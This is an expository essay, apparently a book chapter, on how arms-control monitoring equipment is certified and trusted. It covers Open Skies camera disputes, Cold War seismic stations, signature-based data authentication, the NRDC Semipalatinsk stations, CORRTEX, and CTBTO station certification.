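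An undated DefenseMirror report gives the commonly quoted figures for Russia's digital cameras, about 300 tests and 64 experts from 22 states. It mentions both aircraft but almost certainly describes the Tu-154M certification of 2016. The experts tested that aircraft's cameras on two days of flights from Maikop, after a pre-certification in April with 50 foreign experts. This timing fits the February submission. At Kubinka they also checked the An-30B's near-infrared sensor and its operating height. The 300 flight and ground tests are Russia's own total for its digital equipment over three years, so not all of them were of the Tu-154M. The experts found that the system complied. The United States approved it on 28 June 2016, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), a week after the 120 days had run out.

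### The American objections

American officials were uneasy about Russian flights before the Tu-154M request. In February 2015 Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee that Open Skies "was designed for a different era". At another hearing that month Representative Mike Rogers asked whether the head of US European Command had refused to support Russian requests under the treaty. Brian McKeon of the Defense Department did not deny it. He said other parts of the policy would ease the specific concerns, but both the concerns and the remedies were in a classified letter, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia's Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA "Concern"* (2015).

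The position of Admiral Cecil Haney, head of US Strategic Command, is less clear. In 2015 he said the flights did not significantly affect his command. In a letter to Rogers that the Washington Free Beacon quoted in 2016, he called the treaty a critical component of Russian intelligence collection against the United States. When he testified on 24 February 2016, USNI News' *STRATCOM Haney Concerned About Russian Surveillance Flights Over U.S* (2016) reported that he was openly concerned, while Inside Defense described him as "unflappable".

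Stewart was clearer in March 2016, when he testified that the quantity of data and "the things you can do with post-processing" would give Russia excellent intelligence on bases, ports and critical infrastructure. General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, warned that Russia could violate the treaty by keeping the raw data and later using advanced enhancement to get past the resolution limit. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who ran the Navy's strategic weapons programmes, got the same question from the same congressman and said he saw no significant concern. He wrote that the images were similar to what commercial satellites offered and added only incrementally to Russia's other sources. The Federation of American Scientists published the two answers together.

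In the treaty's defence, Brookings' *The case for Open Skies* pointed out in March 2016 that the commission had been discussing digital sensors for about a decade, that the United States was buying its own, and that State Department and Joint Chiefs officials considered the Russian system to be within the treaty. The 30-centimetre resolution limit had not changed. The Stimson Center added that anyone could buy satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimetres (Spitzer puts the best commercial satellites at about 30). Amy Woolf, the congressional analyst, told a House committee that the negotiators' fear of images leaking to outsiders now seemed "almost quaint" (Woolf 2019).

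*Russia Goes Digital*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that a Pentagon spokesman also said Russia would share all its photographs. The State Department had complained for some time that Russia was not handing over first-generation copies of its film from flights over the United States, which made this reply less reassuring. A common digital format at least makes such copies easy to produce and identical to the original.

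Rand was worried about data that Russia was supposed to have erased, but the resolution limit applies to the finished images, so none of these replies fully answers him. The safeguards against a hidden copy are the supervised erasure and the search of the aircraft, and the search is the weaker of the two. It's less clear how much a hidden copy would be worth. Orych says that the sensor group worked for over seven years to ensure that no known technique could sharpen the images to a resolution finer than 30 centimetres. If the group succeeded, Russia would have gained little from the raw data with the methods of 2015, though better methods could come later.

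Stewart's point about quantity is also partly right. Spitzer, who supports the treaty, accepts that colour and digital access add value. Near-infrared images can reveal camouflage made from cut branches, because dying leaves look different from living ones, and limiting resolution does not prevent this. An aircraft can also fly below cloud that blocks a satellite's view. But these advantages were legal and open to every member. The United States had not yet adopted them, and whether it did so depended on its own budget.

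### September 2018

Russia had been planning a new observation aircraft since 2006, when it approved the first money for two Tupolev Tu-214ONs. Russian officials told the 2010 review conference that the programme would cost 220 million dollars. The certification event for both aircraft opened at Kubinka, near Moscow, on 2 September 2018, and the dispute that followed lasted about two weeks:

- **11 September.** The event ended. Of the 23 participating states, 22 approved the aircraft and the US delegation declined to sign, without explanation, according to Reif (2018), in *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*.
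- **12 September.** Sergei Ryzhkov, head of Russia's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, said that the American delegate had cited "direct instructions from Washington". He called the refusal a breach of the treaty.
- **18 September.** Andrea Thompson, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a Senate committee that the government had needed to consult more technical experts and would decide within a day.
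- **19 September.** The United States informed the other members that it would certify the aircraft.
- **20 September.** A State Department official told Defense News that an extensive review, with experts from allied and partner countries, had verified that the aircraft and sensor met every requirement.
- **24 or 26 September.** The United States gave its formal approval at a meeting of the OSCC. Reif gives the earlier date and Spitzer the later one.

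Thompson's remark about technical experts is the only reason an American official gave in public. She did not say what the experts discussed or why they had not discussed it before, so the remark explains little. The aircraft carried a camera that the members had already approved in 2016 for two other Russian types. Only seven of the treaty's 34 members were outside NATO, so at least 15 of the 22 states that approved the aircraft must have been American allies. A new aircraft can still raise new questions, because its windows and camera mounts differ and it has more room to hide equipment, but no official has said that any such question arose.

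Everything beyond that is conjecture. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Denies Russian Plane Permission for Reconnaissance Flights, Official Says* reported Ryzhkov's view that Washington could not accept being five to seven years behind Russia. It also quoted Steffan Watkins, a Canadian-based analyst, as saying there was "absolutely no technical or treaty-related reason" for the denial. Ryzhkov had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and Watkins inferred it from the fact that the camera was identical.

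Another possible explanation for the refusal is suspicion about other sensors. According to The War Zone's *House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Raises Alarm*, early reports had suggested that the Tu-214ON would carry an imaging radar, but it entered service with the same digital cameras as the Tu-154M and flew over the United States in April 2019. The refusal may also have been part of a wider dispute, since the United States was already restricting some Russian flights in response to Russia's limit on flights over Kaliningrad.

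The defence act that President Trump had signed on 13 August is sometimes mentioned too. It made funding for new American aircraft and sensors conditional on countermeasures against Russia, and it restricted American participation in OSCC votes on infrared and radar sensors. Neither provision covered a Russian aircraft with optical cameras, so the act didn't require the delegation to refuse, though it does show the mood in Congress. Spitzer (2018), in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime*, says that the reasons for the delay have not been made public.

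### The American and German programmes

The United States chaired the group that wrote the rules for digital cameras, with the slogan "faster, cheaper, better", but took longer than Russia to buy one. A presidential directive of March 2012 required the Pentagon to find the money. The Air Force asked for bids in September 2015, and in February 2016 it awarded a $36.6 million contract for the Digital Visual Imaging System (DVIS) to KIHOMAC, a Virginia company. KIHOMAC had three years to equip two OC-135B aircraft, which were converted Boeing jets from the 1960s.

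By April 2020 one aircraft was in testing and the other still used film. The estimated cost had risen to 43.9 million dollars and the completion date had slipped to February 2021, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Is Down To One Tired Old Jet* (2020). The House Armed Services Committee blamed technical problems with the sensors. The design was complicated, with ten cameras for high altitude, five for medium and four for low, and software had to stitch their pictures together. Spitzer expected processing to take several days, whereas technicians could usually develop film overnight, but The War Zone reported that DVIS would shorten processing dramatically.

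The aircraft were the larger expense. Several missions had ended early because of technical faults, and the administration asked Congress for 222 million dollars to buy two replacements. The Heritage Foundation (2020) put the total for aircraft and digital sensors at about 250 million. In March 2020 the Pentagon postponed the aircraft contract until it knew whether the United States would stay in the treaty, and by November the United States had left.

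Germany lost its only observation aircraft in a mid-air collision in 1997, and the Bundestag did not approve a new one until November 2015. Lufthansa Technik converted a little-used Airbus A319 and handed it over in June 2019. The project cost about 120 million euros, including the aircraft, the conversion and crew training. The air force aimed to have the aircraft certified in the autumn of 2020. Hensoldt, a German defence company, says its portable unit for this aircraft turns raw files into finished Open Skies images at more than a gigabyte a second and writes up to four identical sets.

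The Airbus was also to be the first Open Skies aircraft with a thermal infrared camera. Germany could not certify the camera in 2019 because the old procedure covered line scanners and was no longer in force. The OSCC had to agree on a new procedure, and a clause in the American defence act made it harder for US delegates to take part in that vote. The clause was aimed at Russian behaviour, but it could also have delayed the German camera's certification, although President Trump reserved the right to set such clauses aside.

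### Safeguard and veto

The need for unanimous agreement was useful in these cases. Russia couldn't fly its camera on observation missions until the most suspicious government had approved it, which gave Russia good reason to share its test results, hold rehearsals and answer questions. The American agencies that distrusted the camera in 2013 got eight months to make their case, and they lost on a technical argument. That is roughly how a safeguard ought to work, although eight months is a long time to decide whether 30-centimetre resolution on a digital camera is equivalent to 30-centimetre resolution on film.

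The same consensus rule lets a government block equipment for unrelated reasons. The 2018 refusal did little harm, mainly because it was short and because a separate dispute over flight quotas had already grounded all observation flights that year. The rule did more damage when Greece and Turkey disagreed about whether to put Cyprus's application to join on the OSCC's agenda, which kept the commission from taking any decisions from January 2011 to July 2012. Such blockages hurt smaller members most. During the 2018 grounding, the Republican senator Bob Corker said that the United States could live without the data but that 32 other countries lacked the alternatives it had.

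A veto is probably unavoidable when the equipment will fly over the vetoing state's territory. It would be easier to accept if the state had to give its reasons, as a host must when it prohibits an observation flight. On 11 September 2018 the American delegation gave no reasons, so Russia could not tell what, if anything, it needed to correct, and the other delegations could not check whether the objection was justified.

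## Early designs for seismic stations on a rival's territory

Open Skies inspectors can examine a camera on the morning of a flight and then sit near it during the flight. A seismic station has to run for years where the monitoring party seldom visits, so the host is alone with it most of the time. American engineers were already working on this problem in the late 1970s, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests.

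The three governments had to overcome an old disagreement about who would control the monitoring. According to the National Academies, in the talks that followed a 1958 conference of experts, the United States and Britain wanted international staff to run the system, while the Soviet Union insisted on controlling whatever operated inside its borders. SIPRI traces the disagreement to sincere beliefs on both sides. American officials thought a promise to disarm was empty without a way to check it, while Soviet officials thought checking a state's military activities before anyone had disarmed was espionage.

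### National seismic stations

By the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators had accepted the idea of improved seismic stations in their country. A Livermore laboratory paper, *Outline of status of national seismic stations (NSS) in CTB negotiations*, records agreement that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would all have them, under a separate verification agreement among only those three. *CTB Negotiations*, a draft British government paper, lists the parts of a station: a seismometer touching firm rock in a deep, narrow borehole, equipment to record its signals or transmit them continuously, and devices to guard against tampering. The United States was building a prototype of the quality it wanted for the stations in the Soviet Union.

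The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records that senior American officials settled on 12 to 15 stations in June 1978. They decided against having many large arrays (groups of instruments that work together) because arrays were expensive and slow to install. Later that month the United States proposed 15 sites, five of them at existing Soviet installations. All the stations would be in place within two years after the treaty took effect, and at least two would later be expanded into arrays of about 25 instruments.

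The Soviet Union wanted to start with its existing stations and equipment, then add better instruments and authenticated data in a second stage. The United States and Britain accepted the two stages but wanted the better equipment everywhere within two years. Until the upgrade, the Soviet Union would have reported on itself using its own seismometers.

In October the United States reduced its request to ten stations, for a ban that would last only three years. The Soviet negotiators replied that such a short ban needed no stations, but that they would accept ten if the United States and Britain each accepted ten as well. British officials could see no technical reason for this condition. In a 1979 paper, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO) noted that the ground at some possible sites was so noisy that a station there would improve Soviet detection only for tests within a few tens of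 kilometres. The Soviet side had indicated that it cared less about technical justification than about "equal obligations".

Britain would accept only one station. In April 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski told President Carter, in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, that the issue had stalled the talks for nearly a year. He suggested that the United States pay for three more British stations, about eight million dollars in all, by quietly reducing what Britain owed for other American help. Carter wrote back that he saw no justification for the grant and that Britain should accept the four stations anyway.

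The instruments caused less trouble with the Soviet side than one might expect. In December 1979 the American negotiator Herbert York reported, in a *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, that the Soviet delegation had accepted American specifications for the seismic part of most of the borehole package. The two sides had still to agree on how closely the output had to be proportional to the ground's motion, how much noise the instrument could add, and how faithfully the data had to be recovered. York also reported that the Soviet delegation responded coolly to a proposal to install and evaluate American stations in the Soviet Union and Alaska, which it thought contained too many preconditions.

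Soviet troops entered Afghanistan later that month, and the strongest objection to the equipment then came from the United States, which had built it. By March 1980 American officials were looking for parts of the prototype that might give away advanced technology, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that spring. They considered replacing those parts with simpler ones, which might have made the station perform worse. They also considered withdrawing an offer to lend the Soviet Union a prototype. *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes a related offer, possibly the same one, in which the United States proposed an American station at Obninsk, near Moscow, in 1979. The Soviet side accepted a few months later, but by then Washington had decided that its new export controls ruled out supplying the equipment.

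A monitoring device can worry its supplier as well as the host and the monitoring party, because a host that is free to inspect a foreign instrument thoroughly may learn how to build one. The Open Skies rule that sensors must be commercially available avoids most of this problem, but the American station contained parts that the Soviet Union could not simply buy.

The disagreements over stations do not fully explain why the talks failed. At the meeting that Brzezinski summarised, General David Jones said that the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not believe a complete test ban was in the national interest. The negotiators suspended their work in 1980.

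### Two parties who both expect cheating

Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, built the prototype in less than 18 months, according to its *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989). Sandia's staff also had to work out how to show that the data could be trusted. Gustavus Simmons, a Sandia mathematician (not the Simmons who chaired the Open Skies sensor group), described the laboratory's solution in a series of papers ending with *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988).

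Simmons assumes that the host and the monitoring party will each deceive the other if they can. Both must still trust the same system, which is meant to show whether the host has broken the treaty. The system has to address the host's fear of leaks and the monitoring party's fear of tampering, and it also has to satisfy third parties, such as other treaty members, who may have to judge a dispute. If the monitoring party announces that a station recorded an explosion and the host accuses it of inventing the recording, these third parties need a way to tell who is lying.

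The simplest protection is for the station to encrypt all its data with a secret key that only the station and the monitoring party hold. With a suitable cipher, any change the host makes turns the message into nonsense when it is decrypted, and the host cannot compose a false message that decrypts into a believable recording. But the host cannot read the data either, so it cannot tell whether the station is sending only ground motion or also radio signals from a nearby base. Few governments would let a rival install such a station on their territory.

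**Readable data with a secret-key authenticator.** The station can instead send the measurements in plain form and attach a short string of digits, the authenticator:

authenticator = A(key, measurements)

Here A is a public calculation that gives a completely different result if anyone changes the key or a single digit of the measurements. The monitoring party repeats the calculation and compares its result with the authenticator it received. The host can now read the measurements, which is a large improvement. It still cannot check the authenticator without the key, and the monitoring party cannot share a key that is in use, because anyone who has it can attach a valid authenticator to a false recording. The monitoring party could give the host each key after it has gone out of use, so that the host could check past traffic, but this would reveal misuse only after the information had left.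 Third parties still could not rely on the recordings, since the monitoring party had the key all along and could have forged any of them.

**Public-key signatures.** In public-key cryptography the key has two halves. The station signs with a private half, which stays inside it, and anyone can check the result with the public half:

signature = S(private key, measurements)

check(public key, measurements, signature) = valid or invalid

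The public key cannot be used to sign messages, so the host and third parties can check every message as it leaves without being able to forge one. This matters more as a treaty gains members, which is why a 1996 Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key methods for the CTBT. The treaty's monitoring stations now sign their data.

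But someone has to put the private key into the station. If the monitoring party does, it may have kept a copy, so the host can dismiss an embarrassing recording as a forgery. If the host does, the monitoring party has even more reason to suspect that the host kept a copy and could forge recordings. Even an honest owner of the key can't easily prove that no copy exists.

Simmons's final scheme deals with this by linking two or more authentication channels, each belonging to a different participant. In a simple version, the monitoring party's unit signs the measurements, and then the host's unit signs both the measurements and the first signature. A recording counts only if both signatures are valid, so each participant has to trust only the unit it contributed. Forging a recording would require the host and the monitoring party to cooperate, which they have little reason to do. If a third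 state worries that they might, it can add its own unit.

Using two signatures also guards against a host disowning its data. A host whose signed data revealed a violation might publish its private key and claim that anybody could have made the recording. If the host's signature were the only one, this would cast doubt on everything the station had ever sent. The monitoring party's signature remains valid evidence because the host cannot have forged it.

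For any of these schemes to work in practice, the station has to sign the time and a running number together with the measurements, so that the recipient can recognise an old message. Otherwise, the host could record a quiet day's data, with its valid signatures, and send it again on the day of a nuclear test.

### Information hidden in an authenticator

A host that can read the measurements and check the signatures may still worry that the signatures themselves carry hidden information. To anyone without the secret key, an authenticator and an encrypted message both look random. A dishonest supplier could, for example, use 32 bits of a 64-bit secret-key authenticator for their declared purpose and the other 32 to carry stolen information, and the host would be unable to tell.

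Public-key signatures reduce this danger but do not always remove it. Many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so one measurement has an enormous number of valid signatures. A device can keep drawing random numbers until the signature ends in the digits its designer wants to send, and that signature will still pass the host's check. Choosing the last eight binary digits takes about 256 attempts on average, which is easy for a modern processor. A station that signs a block of data every ten seconds makes 8,640 signatures a day, so it can leak 8,640 bytes, or several pages of text.

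A hidden channel matters only if the station has something to leak. The host can already read the seismometer's recordings, so the channel would be most useful if the station contained a second, undeclared sensor. The host therefore has reason to examine the equipment as well as the traffic.

A second signature from the host's unit does not solve the problem, because the monitoring party's unit still chooses its own random numbers. The parties can use a method that allows only one valid signature for each message, which leaves the device nothing to choose. Alternatively, both parties can contribute to each random number so that neither controls the result and the host can confirm that the device used it. Joint control of the equipment also helps. For instance, the host can take a signing unit apart before anyone loads a key, and the monitoring party can then load its key into an identical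 unit and seal it. The host's inspection comes first because a host that examined the unit after the key was loaded might copy the key.

The host could also hold each message briefly and inspect it before sending it on. The host could then block data, but the consecutive numbers on the messages would reveal the gap.

### If the sensor is not sound

Simmons calls the result of nearly two decades of work a complete technical solution. He assumes that a data acquisition system already exists and that the participants can cheat only by forging, changing or resending its output. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it means the solution is complete only from the signing unit to the reader.

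Signatures cannot expose a substituted seismometer, or a false signal that the host feeds into the cable before the signing unit. Two signatures might even make matters worse, because an arbiter would see a recording that both sides had vouched for. The host could also run heavy machinery nearby to drown out small tremors. Signatures would not reveal that either, though the recording would show more noise.

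The design of the national seismic station gave some physical protection against tampering. A seismometer deep in a narrow borehole is hard to reach without leaving signs, particularly if the unit that signs its data is beside it and there are sensors to detect tampering. A borehole also suits the host, and it is rare for one feature to suit both sides. Sandia National Laboratories later planned experiments with a vertical string of instruments in a two-kilometre borehole in Texas, partly because one hole is less intrusive for the host than an array spread over several square kilometres.

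Recordings from other places help too, though the statistics behind them are easy to misuse. Van der Vink and Paine give a formula for combining independent estimates of an explosion's size:

F = e^(ln K / √Z)

K is the uncertainty factor of each method, Z is the number of methods and F is the factor for all of them together. Three methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two give a combined factor of about 1.5. Stations inside the Soviet Union would have made it possible to combine methods this way, because they would have recorded kinds of wave that distant stations often miss. But the formula applies to random errors, not to deliberate falsification by the host. Protection against falsification depends on how many of the instruments the host can reach.

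### The stations near Semipalatinsk

In 1986 two non-governmental groups took into the field work that diplomats had left unfinished. That May, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to place seismic stations near each country's main test site. Cochran (1987), who had negotiated the agreement and plainly wanted a test ban, describes what followed in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*.

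The NRDC raised about a million dollars in three weeks and obtained an American export licence in just over a week, a striking change from 1980. The first station was running at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan by 9 July. Two more followed at Bayanaul and Karasu by the end of August. All three were about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site.

The American side supplied the instruments, which at first were ordinary surface seismometers with battery-powered recorders, most of them on loan from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. Scripps then bought more than $600,000 worth of better equipment, including borehole seismometers that the manufacturer had to build specially. The Soviet side prepared the sites by drilling boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, building a vault over each, and bringing in electricity and trailers for the recorders and staff.

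Cochran mentions no formal inspection of the instruments by either side and no signing of data. The project relied instead on having people from both countries at the stations. Pairs of American seismologists took turns working there with Soviet colleagues, and the two teams installed and calibrated the better instruments together. The stations recorded on magnetic tape at the site, and having people beside the recorders made cryptography much less necessary. But this required someone to live in a trailer on the Kazakh steppe, and a permanent network of unattended stations could not work that way.

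When the Soviet government ended its pause in testing in February 1987, it required the stations to shut down around each Soviet test. A military official flew in a few days beforehand, and the staff followed an agreed procedure to switch off and seal the instruments. An official returned the day after the explosion so that the staff could restart them. Getting the American team to all three sites took so long that the stations were off for about half the time during the first few tests.

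Cochran argued that the shutdowns did not defeat the purpose, which was to show that stations could reveal secret tests. The Soviet Union had not announced its tests before, and the shutdowns gave the NRDC formal notice of them. He was right about a demonstration, but under a real ban, a host with the right to shut down the nearest stations could test while they were off. Other stations might still detect the explosion, and a shutdown request would arouse suspicion, but those are reasons to refuse the host such a right.

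The American government also made access difficult. It would not let visiting Soviet seismologists see the proposed station sites around the Nevada test site unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring technique. Cochran regarded this as obstruction for propaganda purposes. He had earlier told the Associated Press that officials barred the visitors because they did not represent the Soviet government. The two teams instead chose the sites from California, using slides, rock samples and geological maps. Scientists later began installing equipment identical to that in Kazakhstan at one site in California and two in Nevada, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets*.

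In 1987 the White House rejected a congressional proposal for 12 government-run stations in the Soviet Union, although the Soviet side appeared willing. The following April, an American university consortium and the US Geological Survey made their own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. By 1993 the resulting network had stations from the Caucasus to Sakhalin and a data collection centre in Obninsk. About 20 stations were planned, along with a similar number in the United States that would send data to Russia.

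### The Joint Verification Experiment

The technique the Soviet visitors had declined to watch was called CORRTEX. The Reagan administration wanted to use it to check compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each government tried out such measurements on one of the other's explosions, the American one in Nevada and the Soviet one at Semipalatinsk.

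CORRTEX works at very close range. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and a recorder at the surface measures how fast the cable shortens. Analysts calculate the size of the explosion from that speed and the properties of the rock.

The method depends heavily on what the host discloses. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that for a test of about 150 kilotons at a depth of 700 metres, an error of one metre in the distance between the device and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Placing the device at one end of its container rather than in the middle can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. Before the experiment, Soviet specialists had objected that CORRTEX was useful for measuring one's own explosions but not a rival's,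 because it would fail if the host lied about the rock or the position of the device. Cochran agreed.

The host also had reason to worry, because the measuring cable ran within ten metres of a nuclear weapon it wanted to keep secret. A seismometer 200 kilometres away poses far less risk to those secrets and needs much less help from the host.

The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans. Their CORRTEX equipment gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit of 150, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported an estimate of 140 from distant Soviet seismometers. The State Department declared that the test had complied. It could well have been right, because the United States claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so the readings were consistent with a yield below the limit. By the same reasoning, a slightly high reading from a Soviet test would not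 have shown a violation, yet the administration had spent years accusing the Soviet Union of violations based on uncertain seismic estimates.

Van der Vink and Paine concentrate on the dispute over yields and do not describe how the two sides examined each other's equipment. They report that outside scientists wanted the yield of the Soviet explosion, along with five earlier yields that Moscow had handed over, to test the accuracy of seismic methods, but the American government refused to release the figures. Cochran testified that a Soviet deputy foreign minister said the Soviet delegation had suggested publishing the data from the experiment and the Americans had declined. The former American negotiator said that the two sides had never agreed to publish. A lawsuit to obtain the figures was dismissed after the Soviet Union dissolved, so the third parties who were supposed to be able to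 check the evidence under Simmons's scheme never saw it.

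## Equipment standards and certification at test-ban monitoring stations

The CTBT mostly avoids the export-control problem that kept American seismic stations out of the Soviet Union around 1980, because it does not require every station to use the same equipment. Its members agree on how well a station must perform, each host country runs equipment that meets those requirements, and international staff in Vienna check that it does.

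### Who does what

The host owns and operates the station. According to the treaty text published by CTBTO, the treaty's organisation, the host must let the Secretariat check the equipment and communication links, and must change anything that falls short of the agreed requirements. The details are in operational manuals, which the Secretariat will maintain and an Executive Council of 51 states will approve once the treaty is in force. The manuals aren't part of the treaty, so members can tighten a noise limit, for example, without sending an amendment to their parliaments. Until the treaty is in force, a Preparatory Commission of the signatories sets the requirements through a technical committee called Working Group B.

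In Open Skies, national experts apply the rules to each aircraft, and any participating state can hold up approval. CTBT members argue over the general requirements and leave international staff to apply them to each station. A government that dislikes a host therefore has little chance to block that host's station, but it has to rely on the staff's examination instead of its own.

The organisation pays most of the costs, although hosts of auxiliary seismic stations pay the routine running costs. A host that pays for construction itself can deduct the cost from its contributions, up to half of what it owes in any year. Common funding removes one excuse for a poorly equipped station, but it makes the network depend on its largest contributors. In 2016 the United States paid more than 20 per cent of a budget of about $120 million, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2016).

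Facility agreements between the organisation and host states cover matters such as access for visiting staff, equipment imports and physical security. As of 2026, agreements are in force with 42 states, which host about 55 per cent of the facilities, according to CTBTO's *Facility Agreements*. Russia's has been in force since December 2006, but the United States, China and Iran have not signed one. The organisation can certify stations without an agreement, and has certified one in Nevada. CTBTO's *Six more IMS stations certified* reports the certification of another near Tehran.

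### What a station must achieve

A seismic station consists of a seismometer, a digitiser that turns its signal into time-stamped numbers, and a communications link. *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a chapter of a manual for seismologists, lists the minimum requirements, which date from 1997. The table compares a primary seismic station with a noble gas station, which looks for radioactive xenon in the air.

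| | Primary seismic station | Noble gas station |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Ground motion from 0.02 to 16 hertz | Four radioactive forms of xenon |
| Sensitivity | Seismometer noise at least 10 decibels below the quietest background at the site | Can detect 1 millibecquerel of xenon-133 per cubic metre of air |
| Timing | Clock accurate to 10 milliseconds, or 1 millisecond between instruments in an array | At least one sample a day, each collected over no more than 24 hours |
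| Delay before data reach Vienna | Less than 5 minutes | No more than 48 hours |
| Data availability | At least 98% | At least 95% |
| Provision for outages | At least 7 days of data in a local or national store | No more than 7 days out of action at a time, or 15 in a year |

Ten decibels is a factor of ten in power. The seismometer's own noise may therefore have at most a tenth of the power of the quietest ground vibration at the site, and the digitiser's noise must be another ten decibels lower:

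instrument noise / quietest ground noise ≤ 1/10 + 1/100 = 0.11

Even at the quietest times, then, the instruments add no more than 11 per cent to the power that the station records.

Because this limit depends on the site, a seismometer that passes on a noisy coast might fail in a quiet desert. The rule saves money where a better instrument would make no difference. But a station can pass the noise test even where the ground is too noisy for it to detect small explosions, so the choice of site needs a separate check.

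The data centre needs the seismic data quickly because it uses the primary stations to estimate where an event occurred. It then requests recordings from auxiliary stations within about 3,300 kilometres of that place. A noble gas station is much slower because it has to collect xenon for many hours, purify it and count its radioactive decays.

The 98 per cent requirement allows a seismic station to lose about a week of data a year. A dishonest host could save its permitted outage for the day of a test, which is a small version of the problem with the Soviet shutdowns near Semipalatinsk.

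The requirements also include a data format. Primary stations send data in short numbered frames, which in the newer version of the format include a description of their contents, so the data centre can read the output of any maker's digitiser in the same way. After an outage, the station sends the newest data first and then works back through what it stored. Security requirements, including digital signatures and tamper-detection devices, apply to all makes of equipment.

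Hosts can meet these requirements with different equipment. At stations that collect radioactive particles, some hosts have an operator change the air filter every day, and others use one of two automatic designs. Old equipment can also qualify. Norway and the United States built the seismic array near Karasjok in 1987 for research on monitoring a test ban, and it passed certification in 2001, according to CTBTO's *Monitoring stations in Norway and Austria certified*.

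### Testing the instruments

A performance standard depends on tests, because manufacturers describe their own products favourably and may not know what other equipment a customer will connect to them. Szekely, Starovoit and colleagues write in *Technical Requirements to Signal Detection at Seismic Stations* (2007) that manufacturers' specifications sometimes misstate the noise of a seismometer in use, because a badly matched amplifier or digitiser adds noise. Three of the paper's five authors worked for the CTBTO.

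The organisation tested every brand of digitiser used in or planned for the network at Sandia National Laboratories. It first compared the published specifications with the requirements and asked manufacturers to improve products that fell short. Sandia then tested representative samples with the final hardware and internal software. In one test, engineers closed off the digitiser's input so that it recorded only its own noise. In another, they fed it a signal synchronised with satellite navigation clocks. One digitiser's time stamps were accurate to about 46 microseconds, well within the 10 milliseconds allowed.

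A seismometer is harder to test because its input is the ground, which never stops moving. Engineers therefore put two seismometers side by side on the same pillar. Both record the same ground motion, but each adds its own random noise. Once the engineers have corrected for any difference in sensitivity, they can calculate:

instrument noise = total power in one record − power common to both records

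Suppose the total is 107 units and the common part is 100, so the instrument's noise is 7 units. If 100 units is the site's quietest background, the limit is 10 units and the seismometer passes.

The engineers used this method at Trafelberg, an underground observatory in the Austrian hills that is unusually quiet for central Europe. The method also exposes equipment problems at working stations. At the Matsushiro station in Japan, a seismometer and its amplifier met the noise limit only below 6 hertz, but the required band extends to 16 hertz, or to 8 hertz for some instruments in large arrays.

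The calculation assumes that the two instruments' errors are unrelated. If a shared defect affects both records in the same way, the method counts the resulting error as ground motion. Two units with the same hidden function could therefore agree perfectly. Pairing instruments from different makers reduces this risk, unless the makers used the same faulty component.

### Certifying a station in Nevada

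The CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* describes four stages for each station: site survey, installation, certification and operation. The treaty gives each station's coordinates, but the survey determines its exact location and design. The CTBTO usually chooses a contractor through an international tender and reviews the work. The host runs the equipment afterwards but does not choose the supplier alone, which gives the monitoring parties some protection.

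The certification of PS47, a primary seismic station near Mina, Nevada, shows what the third stage involves. Sandia helped American station operators prepare for certification, and *Certification of U.S. International Monitoring System Stations*, by Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, describes the procedure as it stood in 2000.

The operator first had to supply maps, land leases, sensor specifications, noise measurements, wiring and power diagrams, software descriptions, an inventory of all equipment and spares, calibration schedules and details of the staff's experience. Sandia compared these documents with a checklist drawn from the organisation's manuals. It also tested the sensors against a calibrated one and checked the digitisers' sensitivity, noise and timing.

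The next step was to show that the whole station worked over time. The organisation required some stations to operate for at least three months before it would certify them. Sandia wrote software that stored every incoming frame in readable form and searched the frames for gaps and faulty values. Sandia used it to check PS47's data availability, status reports and signatures. Changing a station's configuration during the trial period could delay the evaluation.

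Sandia's staff then visited the station for a rehearsal. They compared the diagrams and inventory with what was there and ran the tests that the Secretariat had said it would use. These included a power failure, a restart, the loss of the satellite clock signal and a remote change of signing key. Staff also checked that the station stored its data when the communications link failed and sent them once the link returned.

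The United States sent the Secretariat a certification manual and arranged the official visit only after the operator had corrected the faults. The Secretariat's team asked questions, ran whatever tests it wanted and sent the United States a written list of issues. The team could divide the list into actions required before certification, strong recommendations, requests for more information and corrections to the documents. Once the American answers satisfied the team, it recommended approval to a Certification Group within the Secretariat, which made the decision.

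This separation of roles is sensible, since the people who negotiate with the host do not have the final word. The evidence is a weaker point, because much of it came from Sandia, which was helping the host and led the American team during the official visit. The Secretariat could choose its own tests, which made it harder for the United States to present only convenient results. But Herrington and colleagues mention no stage at which the visitors searched the equipment for undeclared functions. The closest step they describe was Sandia's own evaluation of some authentication devices, which included a review of their software security.

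Operators and manufacturers also had trouble signing data, partly because the Secretariat was late in giving them detailed specifications. An organisation that lets many companies supply equipment has to tell them exactly what the equipment must do.

### After certification

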